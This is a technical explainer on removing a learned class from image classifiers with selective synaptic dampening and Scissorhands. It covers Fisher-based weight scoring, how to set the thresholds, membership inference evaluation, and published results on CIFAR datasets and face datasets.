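# Removing learned classes from vision models by dampening or pruning weights: selective synaptic dampening, Scissorhands and how to judge them

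## What it means to remove a class from an image classifier

Class unlearning means editing a trained image classifier so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on one of its classes. It is a form of machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a model without training a new one. Two methods, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) and Scissorhands, find the network weights that matter most to the unwanted class, then shrink or reset them.

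A typical case starts with a ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The owner wants the network to lose the class "rocket" and keep the other 99. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) removed this class in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, the paper that introduced SSD. Their original network correctly labelled 80.9% of rocket images and 76.3% of images from the other classes. After SSD changed 1.7% of the network's weights, accuracy fell to 0% on rockets and to 74.5% on the other classes.

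The forget set is the training data whose influence is to be removed, here the 500 training images of rockets. The retain set is the rest of the training data, here 49,500 images. The retrained model is a network of the same design, trained from scratch on only the retain set. It is the usual standard of comparison because it is the network the owner would have had if nobody had collected the rocket images.

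Foster and colleagues' retrained model scored 0% on rockets and 72.8% on the other classes, so the edited network did better on the classes both were meant to keep. This is weak evidence for the edited network, because the retrained model's lower score probably comes from the way the training runs went. When Foster and colleagues repeated the exercise with four other classes, the retrained models always scored between 72.8% and 73.1%, about three points below the original, so the drop hardly depends on which class is missing.

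They do not state whether these accuracies come from training or test images. The levels suggest test images, since networks of this sort fit their training data almost perfectly. Wu and Harandi (2024) measured 99.98% accuracy for a retrained CIFAR-100 model on the training images of the retain set in *Scissorhands*.

### Why people want removal, and why they avoid retraining

Both papers start from deletion rights. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds. These include withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, according to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Erasing data from a trained model may be technically complex, as noted in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on a December 2024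 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the same opinion, national authorities can impose measures ranging from a fine to deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself, according to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024). Whether deletion would be proportionate depends partly on whether the model can be retrained. Unlawful processing during development can also affect whether a later deployment is lawful (EDPB slides, 2025).

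The legal right to deletion is a reason to remove a class only when the class is a person, as in a face recogniser. No one has that right over a class such as "rocket". In most other classifiers, one person's photographs are spread across many classes, and removing them is a different task with a different target.

Faulty data is another reason for unlearning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, mention biased or corrupted samples and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) applies unlearning to training images with wrong labels. It judges the results only by test accuracy and computing time because it aims to recover lost accuracy rather than protect privacy.

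Some model owners want to remove an ability. Wu and Harandi used Scissorhands to stop Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, from producing nudity. The worry in such cases is that the ability will come back. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* found that in language models, a little further training typically restored what almost all the tested methods had seemed to remove.

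The reason for removing a class determines what counts as success. Someone answering a deletion request has to check whether traces of the data remain in the model, while someone cleaning up bad labels can stop once test accuracy recovers.

Retraining would serve all of these purposes, but it takes more time and computing than editing. In the rocket case it took 1,805 seconds, about half an hour, on one graphics card. The SSD run took 120 seconds, of which about 111 went on loading the model and measuring the result, so the edit itself took around nine. For an owner with a network this small and the training data at hand, retraining is worth serious consideration. Editing becomes more useful as models get larger and deletion requests more frequent. Wu and Harandi point out that many models in production need long training and substantial computing resources, and each new request would start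 that process again. Retraining also requires the owner to store the training data indefinitely. An advantage of small benchmarks is that researchers can feasibly retrain the model and check an edit against the result.

### Three removal tasks

The forget set need not be a class. Researchers work on three tasks, and a good result looks different in each.

In whole-class removal, the forget set contains every training image with a given label. In subclass removal, it contains only part of a class, and the label stays in use. The standard dataset for testing subclass removal is CIFAR-20, which groups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones. Rockets, for example, share a vehicle label with lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors. In random removal, the forget set is a random sample of the training data, so each class loses only a few images.

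Foster and colleagues ran all three on a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy on the removed category or images for the original network and for the one retrained without them.

| Removed | Dataset | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, whole class | CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 0.0% |
| Mushroom, subclass | CIFAR-20 | 72.2% | 10.5% |
| Rocket, subclass | CIFAR-20 | 79.3% | 10.7% |
| Lamp, subclass | CIFAR-20 | 72.7% | 23.0% |
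| Baby, subclass | CIFAR-20 | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| Sea, subclass | CIFAR-20 | 96.3% | 91.5% |
| 100 random images | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 94.1% |

The zero in the first row follows from the labels. None of the retrained network's training images were labelled "rocket", so every training step pushed the score for "rocket" down in favour of another label. The network therefore assigns rocket images to the other 99 classes, which always counts as wrong. It may still have learned many features that would help distinguish rockets from other things.

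In subclass removal, the correct label is still available, so the score depends on how much the removed images resemble the others under that label. Photographs of the sea look much like the clouds, plains and mountains that share their label, so a network retrained without sea images usually still classifies them correctly. An edit that drove accuracy on sea images to 0% would therefore overshoot badly. Rockets look little like tractors, so a network retrained without them is less likely to classify them as vehicles. The architecture also matters. A Vision Transformer retrained without rockets still classified 22.3% of them as vehicles, twice the ResNet-18's figure. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) also reports that the retrained model's behaviour differs completely from one subclass to another.

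When the removed images are chosen at random, a network retrained without them classifies them about as accurately as any other new images, because it still learns from many other examples of each class. After Wu and Harandi removed a random 10% of CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored 75.1% on the removed images and 74.7% on the test set.

Although removing a whole class is reputed to be the easy kind of unlearning, its difficulty seems to depend a good deal on the data and on how aggressive the further training is. *CoUn* (2025) reports that when the class "truck" was removed, even plain fine-tuning (further training on the retain set alone) came close to the retrained model, and attributes this to the weaker entanglement between forget and retain data. By contrast, after Wu and Harandi fine-tuned a face recogniser to remove 10% of its identities, it still recognised 99.94% of the training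 images of those people.

### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network turns an image into a score for each class through a series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and their values store everything it retains from training.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For classifiers, the usual loss on one image is $\ell = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the network gives "rocket" a probability of 0.9 on a rocket image, the loss is about 0.11, and it rises to about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

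The gradient gives the slope $\partial \ell / \partial w$ for each weight $w$, which is how fast the loss changes when that weight moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope and goes over the whole dataset many times. After training, the slopes can also indicate which weights matter for a class. A weight matters for recognizing rockets if the loss on rocket images changes sharply with it, and probably doesn't if the loss barely changes. One pass through the rocket images gives every weight a score. SSD computes this score from squared gradients (Fisher scores), and Scissorhands from the gradient multiplied by the weight.

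The methods assume that some weights matter far more to one class than to the rest. Foster and colleagues support this assumption with earlier findings that deep networks memorise particular training examples and that their later layers become highly specialised. Weights that serve edges, textures and general shapes should matter to every class, so they should be kept. If the assumption holds, dampening or pruning the few weights that serve mainly one class, such as rockets, will have little effect on the other classes.

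*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it matters which weights are changed. The paper studies SalUn, which picks the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set and trains only those to give wrong answers for the unwanted class. When the researchers used a random half instead, accuracy on the removed class still fell to 0%, and just as much information about the class remained inside the network. They also compared the weights chosen for different classes and concluded that the choice is barely specific to the class. The overlap they report on CIFAR-10 means that two classes share about 57% of their chosen weights.

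That overlap figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random halves would already share 50%. The random-half result is stronger evidence, but it comes from a method that forgets through further training and selects half the network. In the rocket case, SSD changed 1.7% of the weights and did no training, so its whole effect has to come from the choice of weights. For methods that select weights and then train, a random selection of the same size is a useful control.

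### Datasets and networks

The same few datasets and networks recur throughout this literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as "truck" and "frog", with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class, as *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes.
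- CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 under its 20 broader labels.
- SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, with the ten digits as classes.
- PinsFaceRecognition holds 17,534 pictures of 105 celebrities, one class per person.
- CelebAMask-HQ is another collection of celebrity faces, from which Wu and Harandi used 307 identities.
- ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, with 18 layers and shortcuts between them.
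- The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Foster and colleagues' version has 85 million weights.

All of these are small by current standards. The face sets come nearest to a real deletion request.

### Membership inference

Accuracy cannot show whether a network retains information about particular images, and for random removal it shows almost nothing. Researchers therefore add a membership inference attack (MIA), which predicts from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The attack works because networks tend to do better on their training images than on new ones, usually with more confidence. The tester collects the model's outputs for known training images and for test images, trains a small second classifier to distinguish them, and then runs that classifier on the forget set. In the rocket case, it classified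 93.4% of the forget set as training data for the original network, 1.0% for the retrained model and 2.2% after SSD.

The attack is often wrong. In the random-removal task, it classified 74.2% of the removed images as training data for Foster and colleagues' retrained model, although that model had not trained on any of them. An MIA score therefore means little without the retrained model's score on the same test. The direction of the scale also varies between papers. Foster and colleagues report how often the attack classifies images as training data, so a removed class should score low. Wu and Harandi report the probability of "not training data", and their retrained models score 100% on a removed class.

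### Is the class gone, and what did its removal cost?

Neither question has a quick answer. On the first, a model can reach 0% accuracy on a class without having anything removed. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) includes a comparison method that blocks the unwanted class's score at inference without changing any weights. On CIFAR-100 test images with a ResNet-18, this method scored 0% on the removed class and 59.8% on the others, against 0% and 59.1% for the retrained model, so it would pass as a perfect removal if judged by accuracy alone.

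Removing a class can reduce accuracy on the remaining classes slightly or severely, even with the same method and dataset. When Foster and colleagues used selective synaptic dampening (SSD) to remove the rocket class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining classes fell by less than two percentage points. In tests by Hatami and colleagues, also with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SSD reduced it from 59.7% to 31.9%.

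## How to run selective synaptic dampening

To run SSD, the owner needs the trained network, one pass through the training data, the images to forget (the forget set) and two settings, the selection threshold α and the dampening constant λ. SSD scores each weight for how much it matters to the forget set and, separately, to the training set as a whole. It then shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set.

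### Scoring the weights

The score is the diagonal Fisher information. For a weight $w_i$ and a set of images $D$ it is

$$F_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x,y)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$. To compute it, take the slope of the loss on each image, square it, and average the squares. The squaring has to come first because slopes of opposite sign would otherwise cancel. If a weight has a slope of 0.3 on one image and −0.3 on another, its average slope is zero, yet it matters to both images, and its Fisher score is 0.09.

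This order is easy to get wrong in code. PyTorch, the library most researchers use, normally returns only the combined gradient for a batch of images. A simple implementation therefore has to process images one at a time, as van de Ven explains in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025). The original SSD code averages the gradients over each batch before squaring them, an error that Lanyon and colleagues found and corrected.

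### From pruning to dampening

Foster and colleagues build up their rule from a much cruder one, which sets every weight with a non-zero score on the forget set to zero:

$$w_i \leftarrow 0 \quad\text{if}\quad F_{\text{forget},i} > 0.$$

This rule would make the network forget everything else along with rockets. Almost any weight that affects the output has a nonzero slope on at least one rocket image, so the rule wipes out most of the network, including the weights for edges and textures.

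The obvious improvement is to compare the two groups of images, and to zero a weight only if its score on the forget set is more than α times its score on the retain set:

$$w_i \leftarrow 0 \quad\text{if}\quad F_{\text{forget},i} > \alpha\, F_{\text{retain},i}.$$

This spares the weights that all classes share. However, a weight just over the threshold gets the same treatment as one far beyond it. Foster and colleagues argue that this makes α hard to set, because a value high enough to protect the other classes selects too few weights for the network to forget the target class.

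Their final rule therefore shrinks the selected weights in proportion to how specialised they are. It also replaces $F_{\text{retain}}$ with $F_{\text{all}}$, the score over the full training set:

$$\text{if } F_{\text{forget},i} > \alpha\, F_{\text{all},i}: \qquad w_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, F_{\text{all},i}}{F_{\text{forget},i}},\; 1\right) w_i .$$

All other weights stay as they are. The minimum with 1 ensures that no weight can grow.

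Take three weights that all have the value 0.40 and differ only in their importance ratio, $F_{\text{forget}}/F_{\text{all}}$. With α = 10 and λ = 1, the rule gives:

| Importance ratio | Selected | Multiplier | New value | Value if pruned instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 | yes | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 100 | yes | 1/100 = 0.01 | 0.004 | 0 |

The last two columns are almost the same because of the settings. A selected weight has a ratio above α, so its multiplier is below λ/α. Here that limit is 0.1, so every selected weight loses more than 90% of its value. Dampening is also close to pruning at the settings Foster and colleagues published. For the face recogniser, they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which lowers the limit to 0.002. Even their mildest setting for removing a class, α = 5 and λ = 1 on the Vision Transformer, cuts each selected weight by more than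 80%.

The final rule also still has the abrupt cutoff it was meant to remove. A weight with a ratio of 9.9 keeps its full value, while one with a ratio of 10.1 keeps less than a tenth. The change would be gradual only if λ equalled α. The multiplier would then start at 1 at the threshold, and a weight with a ratio of 20 would keep half its value. Setting the selected weights to zero at the same α and comparing the two networks would show whether the proportional shrinking contributes anything.

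### Using the full training set as the reference

The retain set changes with every request, so $F_{\text{retain}}$ would need a new pass through nearly all the data each time, while $F_{\text{all}}$ needs only one pass in total. Foster and colleagues consider the two nearly identical because the forget set is usually a small part of the data. *FiCABU* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which adapts SSD for small devices, also calls the difference negligible.

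That is true of most weights, but less so of the specialised ones that SSD is supposed to select. If the forget set makes up a share $s$ of the training data, then

$$F_{\text{all}} = s\,F_{\text{forget}} + (1-s)\,F_{\text{retain}}.$$

If a weight matters only for rockets, its $F_{\text{retain}}$ is zero, so dividing $F_{\text{forget}}$ by $F_{\text{retain}}$ would give an infinite importance ratio. Dividing by $F_{\text{all}}$ gives a ratio of 100, because rockets are 1% of CIFAR-100 and $F_{\text{all}}$ is therefore 0.01 times $F_{\text{forget}}$. In general, if the forget set is a fraction $s$ of the training data, no weight can have a ratio above $1/s$.

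This hardly matters on CIFAR-100, where a threshold of 10 against the full training set works like a threshold of 11 against the retain set. With λ = 1, each selected weight then keeps between 1% and 10% of its value. On CIFAR-20, where a class is 5% of the data, the highest possible ratio is 20, and a threshold of 10 works like one of 19. On CIFAR-10, where a class is 10% of the data, the highest possible ratio is 10, so α = 10 selects no weights. Foster and colleagues did not run into this problem because they removed whole classes only from CIFAR-100, CIFAR-20 and the face data. Someone removing one of ten classes should lower α or compute $F_{\text{retain}}$. These limits assume scores computed image by image; averaging over batches before squaring can push the ratios well above them.

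### The steps in order

1. After training, pass the whole training set through the network once, without updating any weights, and store $F_{\text{all}}$ for every weight.
2. Discard the training data, if the aim is to avoid keeping it.
3. When a removal request arrives, compute $F_{\text{forget}}$ on the images to be forgotten.
4. Select each weight whose $F_{\text{forget}}$ exceeds α times its $F_{\text{all}}$.
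5. Multiply each selected weight by λ$F_{\text{all}}/F_{\text{forget}}$, or by 1 if that is smaller.

The last step of the published pseudocode works only for positive weights, because it sets the new weight to the smaller of the shrunken weight and the original. If a weight of −0.40 has a multiplier of 0.05, the shrunken value is −0.02. The smaller of the two is −0.40, so the weight doesn't change. Networks have many negative weights, so a literal implementation would leave much of the edit undone. The formula in the paper's main text is correct because it applies the minimum to the multiplier instead.

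Step 3 needs images of the class to be removed, so an owner who discarded all the training data in step 2 must get them from somewhere else, perhaps from the person making the request. A modest number may be enough, as Cho and colleagues scored the forget class on a batch of 64 images. The owner also needs labelled images of the remaining classes to check for damage. Without the training data, nobody can train a model from scratch for comparison.

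For later requests, Foster and colleagues suggest reusing the stored $F_{\text{all}}$, since each edit changes only a small fraction of the weights. They expect outdated scores to do no harm beyond protecting some weights unnecessarily, because the scores still include those weights' importance to a class that has already been removed. Reusing the scores may also have the opposite effect. After an edit, the network fits the remaining classes a little less well, which makes the slopes on their images steeper. $F_{\text{forget}}$ for the next class then rises while the stored $F_{\text{all}}$ stays fixed, so more weights cross the threshold. If the data are still available, recomputing $F_{\text{all}}$ after each edit avoids both problems. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD, which has no repair step, can handle only a limited number of requests before performance on the remaining classes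 declines.

The same rule works with very small forget sets. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies it to one training record at a time, again with a threshold of 10 and a dampening constant of 1.

### Why squared gradients can measure importance

Foster and colleagues justify the score through the second derivative of the loss, also called its curvature. At the end of training, the average loss is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero for every weight and is little help in identifying which ones matter. Moving a weight by a small amount $\delta$ changes the average loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, where $h$ is the second derivative, so the network cannot easily do without a weight whose $h$ is large.

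Second derivatives are expensive to compute for millions of weights, but there is a way around this. For any image, the probabilities $p(y)$ that the network gives to the possible labels add up to 1, whatever the weights are. Differentiating that sum twice with respect to a weight $w$ therefore gives zero:

$$\sum_y p(y)\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y)}{\partial w}\right)^2 + \frac{\partial^2 \ln p(y)}{\partial w^2}\right] = 0.$$

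The loss is $-\ln p(y)$, so the average squared slope of the loss equals its average second derivative. Squared slopes need only first derivatives, which every training library computes.

The equality holds when the average weights each label by the probability the network gives it. SSD instead uses only the correct label, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature. It is especially inaccurate in large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, where the squared slopes approach zero but the curvature usually does not. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also distinguishes the two versions of the Fisher.

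In a network with two classes and a single output score, the squared slope and the curvature of the loss with respect to that score are both 0.25 when the correct class has a probability of 0.5. At a probability of 0.99, the curvature is 0.0099 and the squared slope is only 0.0001, about a hundredth as much. So Foster and colleagues' statement that the diagonal of the Fisher matrix is equivalent to the second derivative doesn't hold for the importance score SSD normally uses.

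SSD's rule depends on the ratio of two scores, so an error that shrinks both by the same factor cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the network fits one class less closely than the others. In the two-class example, an image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.9 adds 100 times as much to the score as one at 0.99, though its curvature is only about nine times as large. Hard images therefore dominate the score, and a class the network has learned poorly will tend to have high scores on many weights. This is one reason to doubt that a single α can suit every class.

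Van de Ven's tests are still good evidence that the score is useful. They compared several versions in elastic weight consolidation, a related method that protects high-scoring weights while a network learns new tasks. On a sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks, final accuracy was 69.5% without protection, 83.3% with the correct-label score and 84.9% with the exact one, so the correct-label score gave most of the benefit with less computation. Kunstner and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher takes no more computation than the correct-label score, since it only requires drawing a label at random from the network's own predictions instead of using the correct one. Anyone who tries this estimate in SSD should search for α again, because in van de Ven's tests on handwritten digits, the best setting for one version was orders of magnitude larger than for another.

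### What the diagonal leaves out

The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. For a ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, that is about 120 trillion entries, or nearly 500 terabytes at four bytes each. To avoid storing all of them, SSD keeps only the diagonal, the one entry per weight that pairs it with itself. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) also keeps only the diagonal for this reason.

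The missing entries describe how changes to pairs of weights jointly affect the loss. Suppose two weights each have a score of 1, and the entry for the pair is 0.98. If both weights move by $\delta$ in the same direction, the loss rises by about $1.98\,\delta^2$. If they move in opposite directions, it rises by only $0.02\,\delta^2$, because the changes nearly cancel. Using only the diagonal gives $\delta^2$ in both cases. In the rocket case, SSD shrinks about 190,000 weights at once without accounting for how those changes combine.

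Also, both the diagonal and the full matrix describe the effects of small changes to the trained weights, but removing over 90% of a weight's value is a large one. The theory gives a reason for the ranking of the weights, but we can't use it to predict what the edited network will do, so the owner has to measure that.

### Results, running time and storage

The rocket result on the ResNet-18 came from α = 10 and λ = 1. It is a favourable example, because rocket was one of the two classes Foster and colleagues used to search for their settings. Their results for some other classes and networks were similar. The MIA columns give the share of the forget set that the membership inference attack classified as training data:

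| Removed class | Network | Forget accuracy, before → after | MIA before | MIA after SSD | MIA retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.9% → 0% | 93.4% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Mushroom, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.1% → 0% | 95.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rocket, CIFAR-100 | Vision Transformer | 94.7% → 0% | 94.4% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Vegetables, CIFAR-20 | ResNet-18 | 86.9% → 0% | 89.5% | 17.0% | 9.7% |
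| Vehicles 2, CIFAR-20 | ResNet-18 | 80.4% → 0% | 82.6% | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| One face (mean of five runs) | ResNet-18 | 97.8% → 0% | 34.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Forget accuracy was zero in every row. The attack's results were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the retrained model's, by up to seven percentage points. But at the same settings, removing "baby" from CIFAR-100 badly damaged the rest of the network.

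In the rocket run, the edit itself took about nine seconds. On a similar task with the same network, Foster and colleagues found that computing $F_{\text{all}}$ in advance saves 84% of SSD's own time, so a further request would then need only a second or two. On the Vision Transformer, which has about eight times as many weights, the whole run took 656 seconds, including roughly 470 for loading and evaluation. Retraining that network took 1,940 seconds.

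SSD processes far fewer images than retraining does. It goes through the 50,000 training images once and then the 500 rocket images. Lanyon and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 networks for 200 passes, so retraining on that schedule would process nearly ten million images.

Correct scoring takes longer, which reduces this advantage. Lanyon and colleagues list 12 seconds for the original SSD code and 373 for their corrected version, with average training times between about 980 and 1,340 seconds. The comparison is rough because they state that the unlearning times include 180 seconds of evaluation, which cannot be true of a 12-second run. Still, it clearly takes minutes rather than seconds to score 50,000 images correctly. An owner who expects several requests needs to do most of that work only once.

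The stored scores consist of one number per weight, or about 44 megabytes for a ResNet-18 at four bytes each. The CIFAR-100 training images take up about 150 megabytes uncompressed. The Vision Transformer has 85 million weights, so its scores need 340 megabytes, more than the images. Discarding a training set this small mainly benefits privacy. It saves substantial space only when the dataset is much larger than the model.

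### Do specialised weights hold the class?

SSD relies on the unwanted class having its own specialised weights. To support this, Foster and colleagues cite *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), which found that memorisation occurs mostly in the deeper layers. Resetting the last few layers to their values from earlier in training, before much memorisation had happened, restored the network's ability to generalise.

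Later work disputes the 2021 account's claim about layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that the final layers are generally not the ones that help memorise an example. Memorisation often depends on around five neurons or channels scattered through the network. This suits SSD quite well, since its rule can select weights in any layer. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also gives evidence against the 2021 account. It recovered correct labels from the layers of networks that had memorised wrong ones, without changing any weights.

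All of this research is about memorising individual examples, usually odd or mislabelled ones, rather than learning classes. The network recognises rockets it has never seen because it has learned what 500 pictures of rockets have in common. Evidence that it stores a strange image in a few places doesn't show that it stores those common features the same way. The rocket result is better evidence for the premise, because SSD removed the class by changing 1.7% of the weights and kept most of the accuracy on the other classes.

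The most detailed study of how Fisher information relates to memorisation, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, is also about individual examples. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) added 500 randomly labelled images of random noise to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-20 until it classified every training image correctly. The noise contains no pattern that would predict the labels, so the network could only have memorised those images.

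They then computed the full Fisher matrix for each layer, including the interactions that SSD drops, and split it into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a combination of weights, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the network's output is to moving the weights along that combination. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so combinations with the highest eigenvalues gave nearly full accuracy on real images but less than 30% on the noise images. The network's memory of the noise images therefore depended on the combinations with low eigenvalues. This is probably because the Fisher matrix is an average over the dataset, so a combination that matters to only one image has its contribution divided by the number of images, while one that matters to every image keeps its full strength. In the last layer, accuracy on real and noise images recovered together.

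This bears only loosely on SSD. A low-eigenvalue combination can involve many weights that each have a high diagonal score. In the earlier example, two weights each had a score of 1, yet moving them in opposite directions hardly mattered. The eigenvalue for that combination is 0.02, and a method that uses only the diagonal can't find it. SSD can't edit the combination separately either, because SSD only shrinks individual weights or leaves them alone. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish their procedure from unlearning, since it doesn't let the user choose which examples the network loses. The study therefore neither confirms nor undermines SSD's premise. The averaging argument does carry over, though. A weight used only for rockets has an $F_{\text{all}}$ a hundredth of its $F_{\text{forget}}$, and the diagonal is enough to detect that.

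Another of their experiments is closer to what SSD does. They computed the Fisher matrix for a single image and removed the combinations of weights that mattered most to it. After they removed nine combinations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, accuracy fell from 100% to 99.8% on training images in general and to 98.7% on images of the same class. The larger drop for the image's own class is a faint sign of class-specific structure. The experiments took about 12 hours of graphics-card time per network, so the full-matrix approach is not a practical replacement for SSD.

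Cho and colleagues found that the weights SSD selects in both the ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer were concentrated in the later layers, apart from the final classification layer, which has few weights. They then applied the SSD rule one layer at a time, starting from the output, and stopped once accuracy on the forget set had fallen to chance. Removing a CIFAR-20 subclass such as rocket from the ResNet-18 this way took about a third of the computation of a full SSD run. For the face recogniser, it took less than a thousandth, and accuracy on the removed face still fell to 0%. This suggests that the edit stopped at the output layer. An edit confined to that layer leaves in place everything the earlier layers have learned about the face, as does the score-blocking method that Hatami and colleagues tested.

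## Setting the dampening thresholds, and how bad settings show

The result of an SSD edit depends mainly on the selection threshold α. If α is too low, SSD shrinks weights that other classes also need, and accuracy on those classes falls. If α is too high, SSD changes too few weights and the network still recognises the unwanted class.

### The published settings

Foster and colleagues used these values:

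| Network and task | α | λ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all CIFAR tasks | 10 | 1 |
| Vision Transformer, whole classes | 5 | 1 |
| Vision Transformer, subclasses | 25 | 1 |
| ResNet-18, faces | 50 | 0.1 |

The selective synaptic dampening paper searched for its two settings, α and λ, with Optuna, a library that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. The search took 50 runs, with α between 0.1 and 100 and λ between 0.1 and 5. It covered only two classes, "rocket" and "vehicles 2", so the results on other classes show how well the settings transfer. The paper used different values of both settings for faces because faces resemble one another much more than CIFAR classes do.

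Foster and colleagues acknowledge that finding good values is a practical limitation of SSD, but point out that α stayed between 5 and 50 across two very different networks. That is still a wide range, given that in one of their cases the network was badly damaged at one value of α and usable at twice that value.

### Removing too much or too little

That case was the class "baby" in CIFAR-100. The ResNet-18's accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.4% to 44.1% with α = 10, but only to 73.0% with α = 20. The network recognised no babies at either setting, so the lower threshold lowered accuracy by another 29 percentage points with no visible benefit.

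The Vision Transformer had the opposite problem. After SSD it still recognised 36.9% of the lamps in CIFAR-100 and 53.5% of the electrical devices in CIFAR-20. The table sets all three failures beside the results of the membership inference attack (MIA):

| Removed class | Network | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | MIA after SSD | MIA retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | ResNet-18 | 76.4% → 44.1% | 72.5% → 0% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
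| Lamp | Vision Transformer | 88.8% → 89.1% | 97.2% → 36.9% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Electrical devices | Vision Transformer | 95.7% → 95.8% | 95.0% → 53.5% | 1.3% | 9.8% |

The attack would not have revealed these failures. Foster and colleagues define good unlearning as matching the retrained model's MIA score, and the lamp edit came within two points of that score. The attack uses only the entropy of the network's outputs, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. If an edit makes the network less sure about lamps, the attack can classify the training images of lamps as unseen even while "lamp" is still the network's top answer. Forget accuracy and retain accuracy together reveal all three failures.

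At the same settings, SSD removed "baby" from the Vision Transformer and "lamp" from the ResNet-18, and accuracy on the other classes fell by less than half a point in each case. The right α therefore depends on the combination of class and network.

The α that produced the Vision Transformer failures is uncertain. The original paper gives 5, but *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) lists the same results under α = 10. If 10 is correct, a lower value might have removed the lamp class.

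*Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) describes the usable values of α as a plateau, where the class is removed and the other classes are nearly unharmed. On the ResNet-18, the plateau for "rocket" runs from about 10 to 80 when it is a class in CIFAR-100, and from about 5 to 25 when the same images are a subclass of CIFAR-20. The published value of 10 is at the bottom of the plateau for removing the whole rocket class, so it is too low for a class whose plateau starts higher, as that of "baby" seems to.

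In the same paper's search on the rocket class, λ had little effect on retain accuracy or the attack's results except at λ = 0, where accuracy dropped sharply. At that setting SSD prunes the selected weights, so the drop is some evidence that dampening works better than pruning. The drop is hard to explain, though, because at α = 10 and λ = 0.1 the selected weights already keep less than 1% of their value. The search also varied α, so a fair comparison would have to hold α fixed.

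### The highest α that can work

The importance ratio can never exceed $1/s$, where $s$ is the forget set's share of the training data, so α must lie below that limit. To see how strict a given α is, substitute $F_{\text{all}} = s\,F_{\text{forget}} + (1-s)\,F_{\text{retain}}$ into the selection rule $F_{\text{forget}} > \alpha F_{\text{all}}$ and collect terms:

$$(1-\alpha s)\,F_{\text{forget}} > \alpha(1-s)\,F_{\text{retain}}.$$

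Below the limit, $1-\alpha s$ is positive, and dividing by it gives

$$F_{\text{forget}} > \frac{\alpha(1-s)}{1-\alpha s}\,F_{\text{retain}}.$$

The fraction is the equivalent threshold against the retain set:

| α | One CIFAR-100 class (s = 0.01) | One CIFAR-20 class (s = 0.05) | One CIFAR-10 class (s = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 36 |
| 10 | 11 | 19 | selects nothing |
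| 15 | 17.5 | 57 | selects nothing |
| 20 | 24.8 | selects nothing | selects nothing |
| 50 | 99 | selects nothing | selects nothing |

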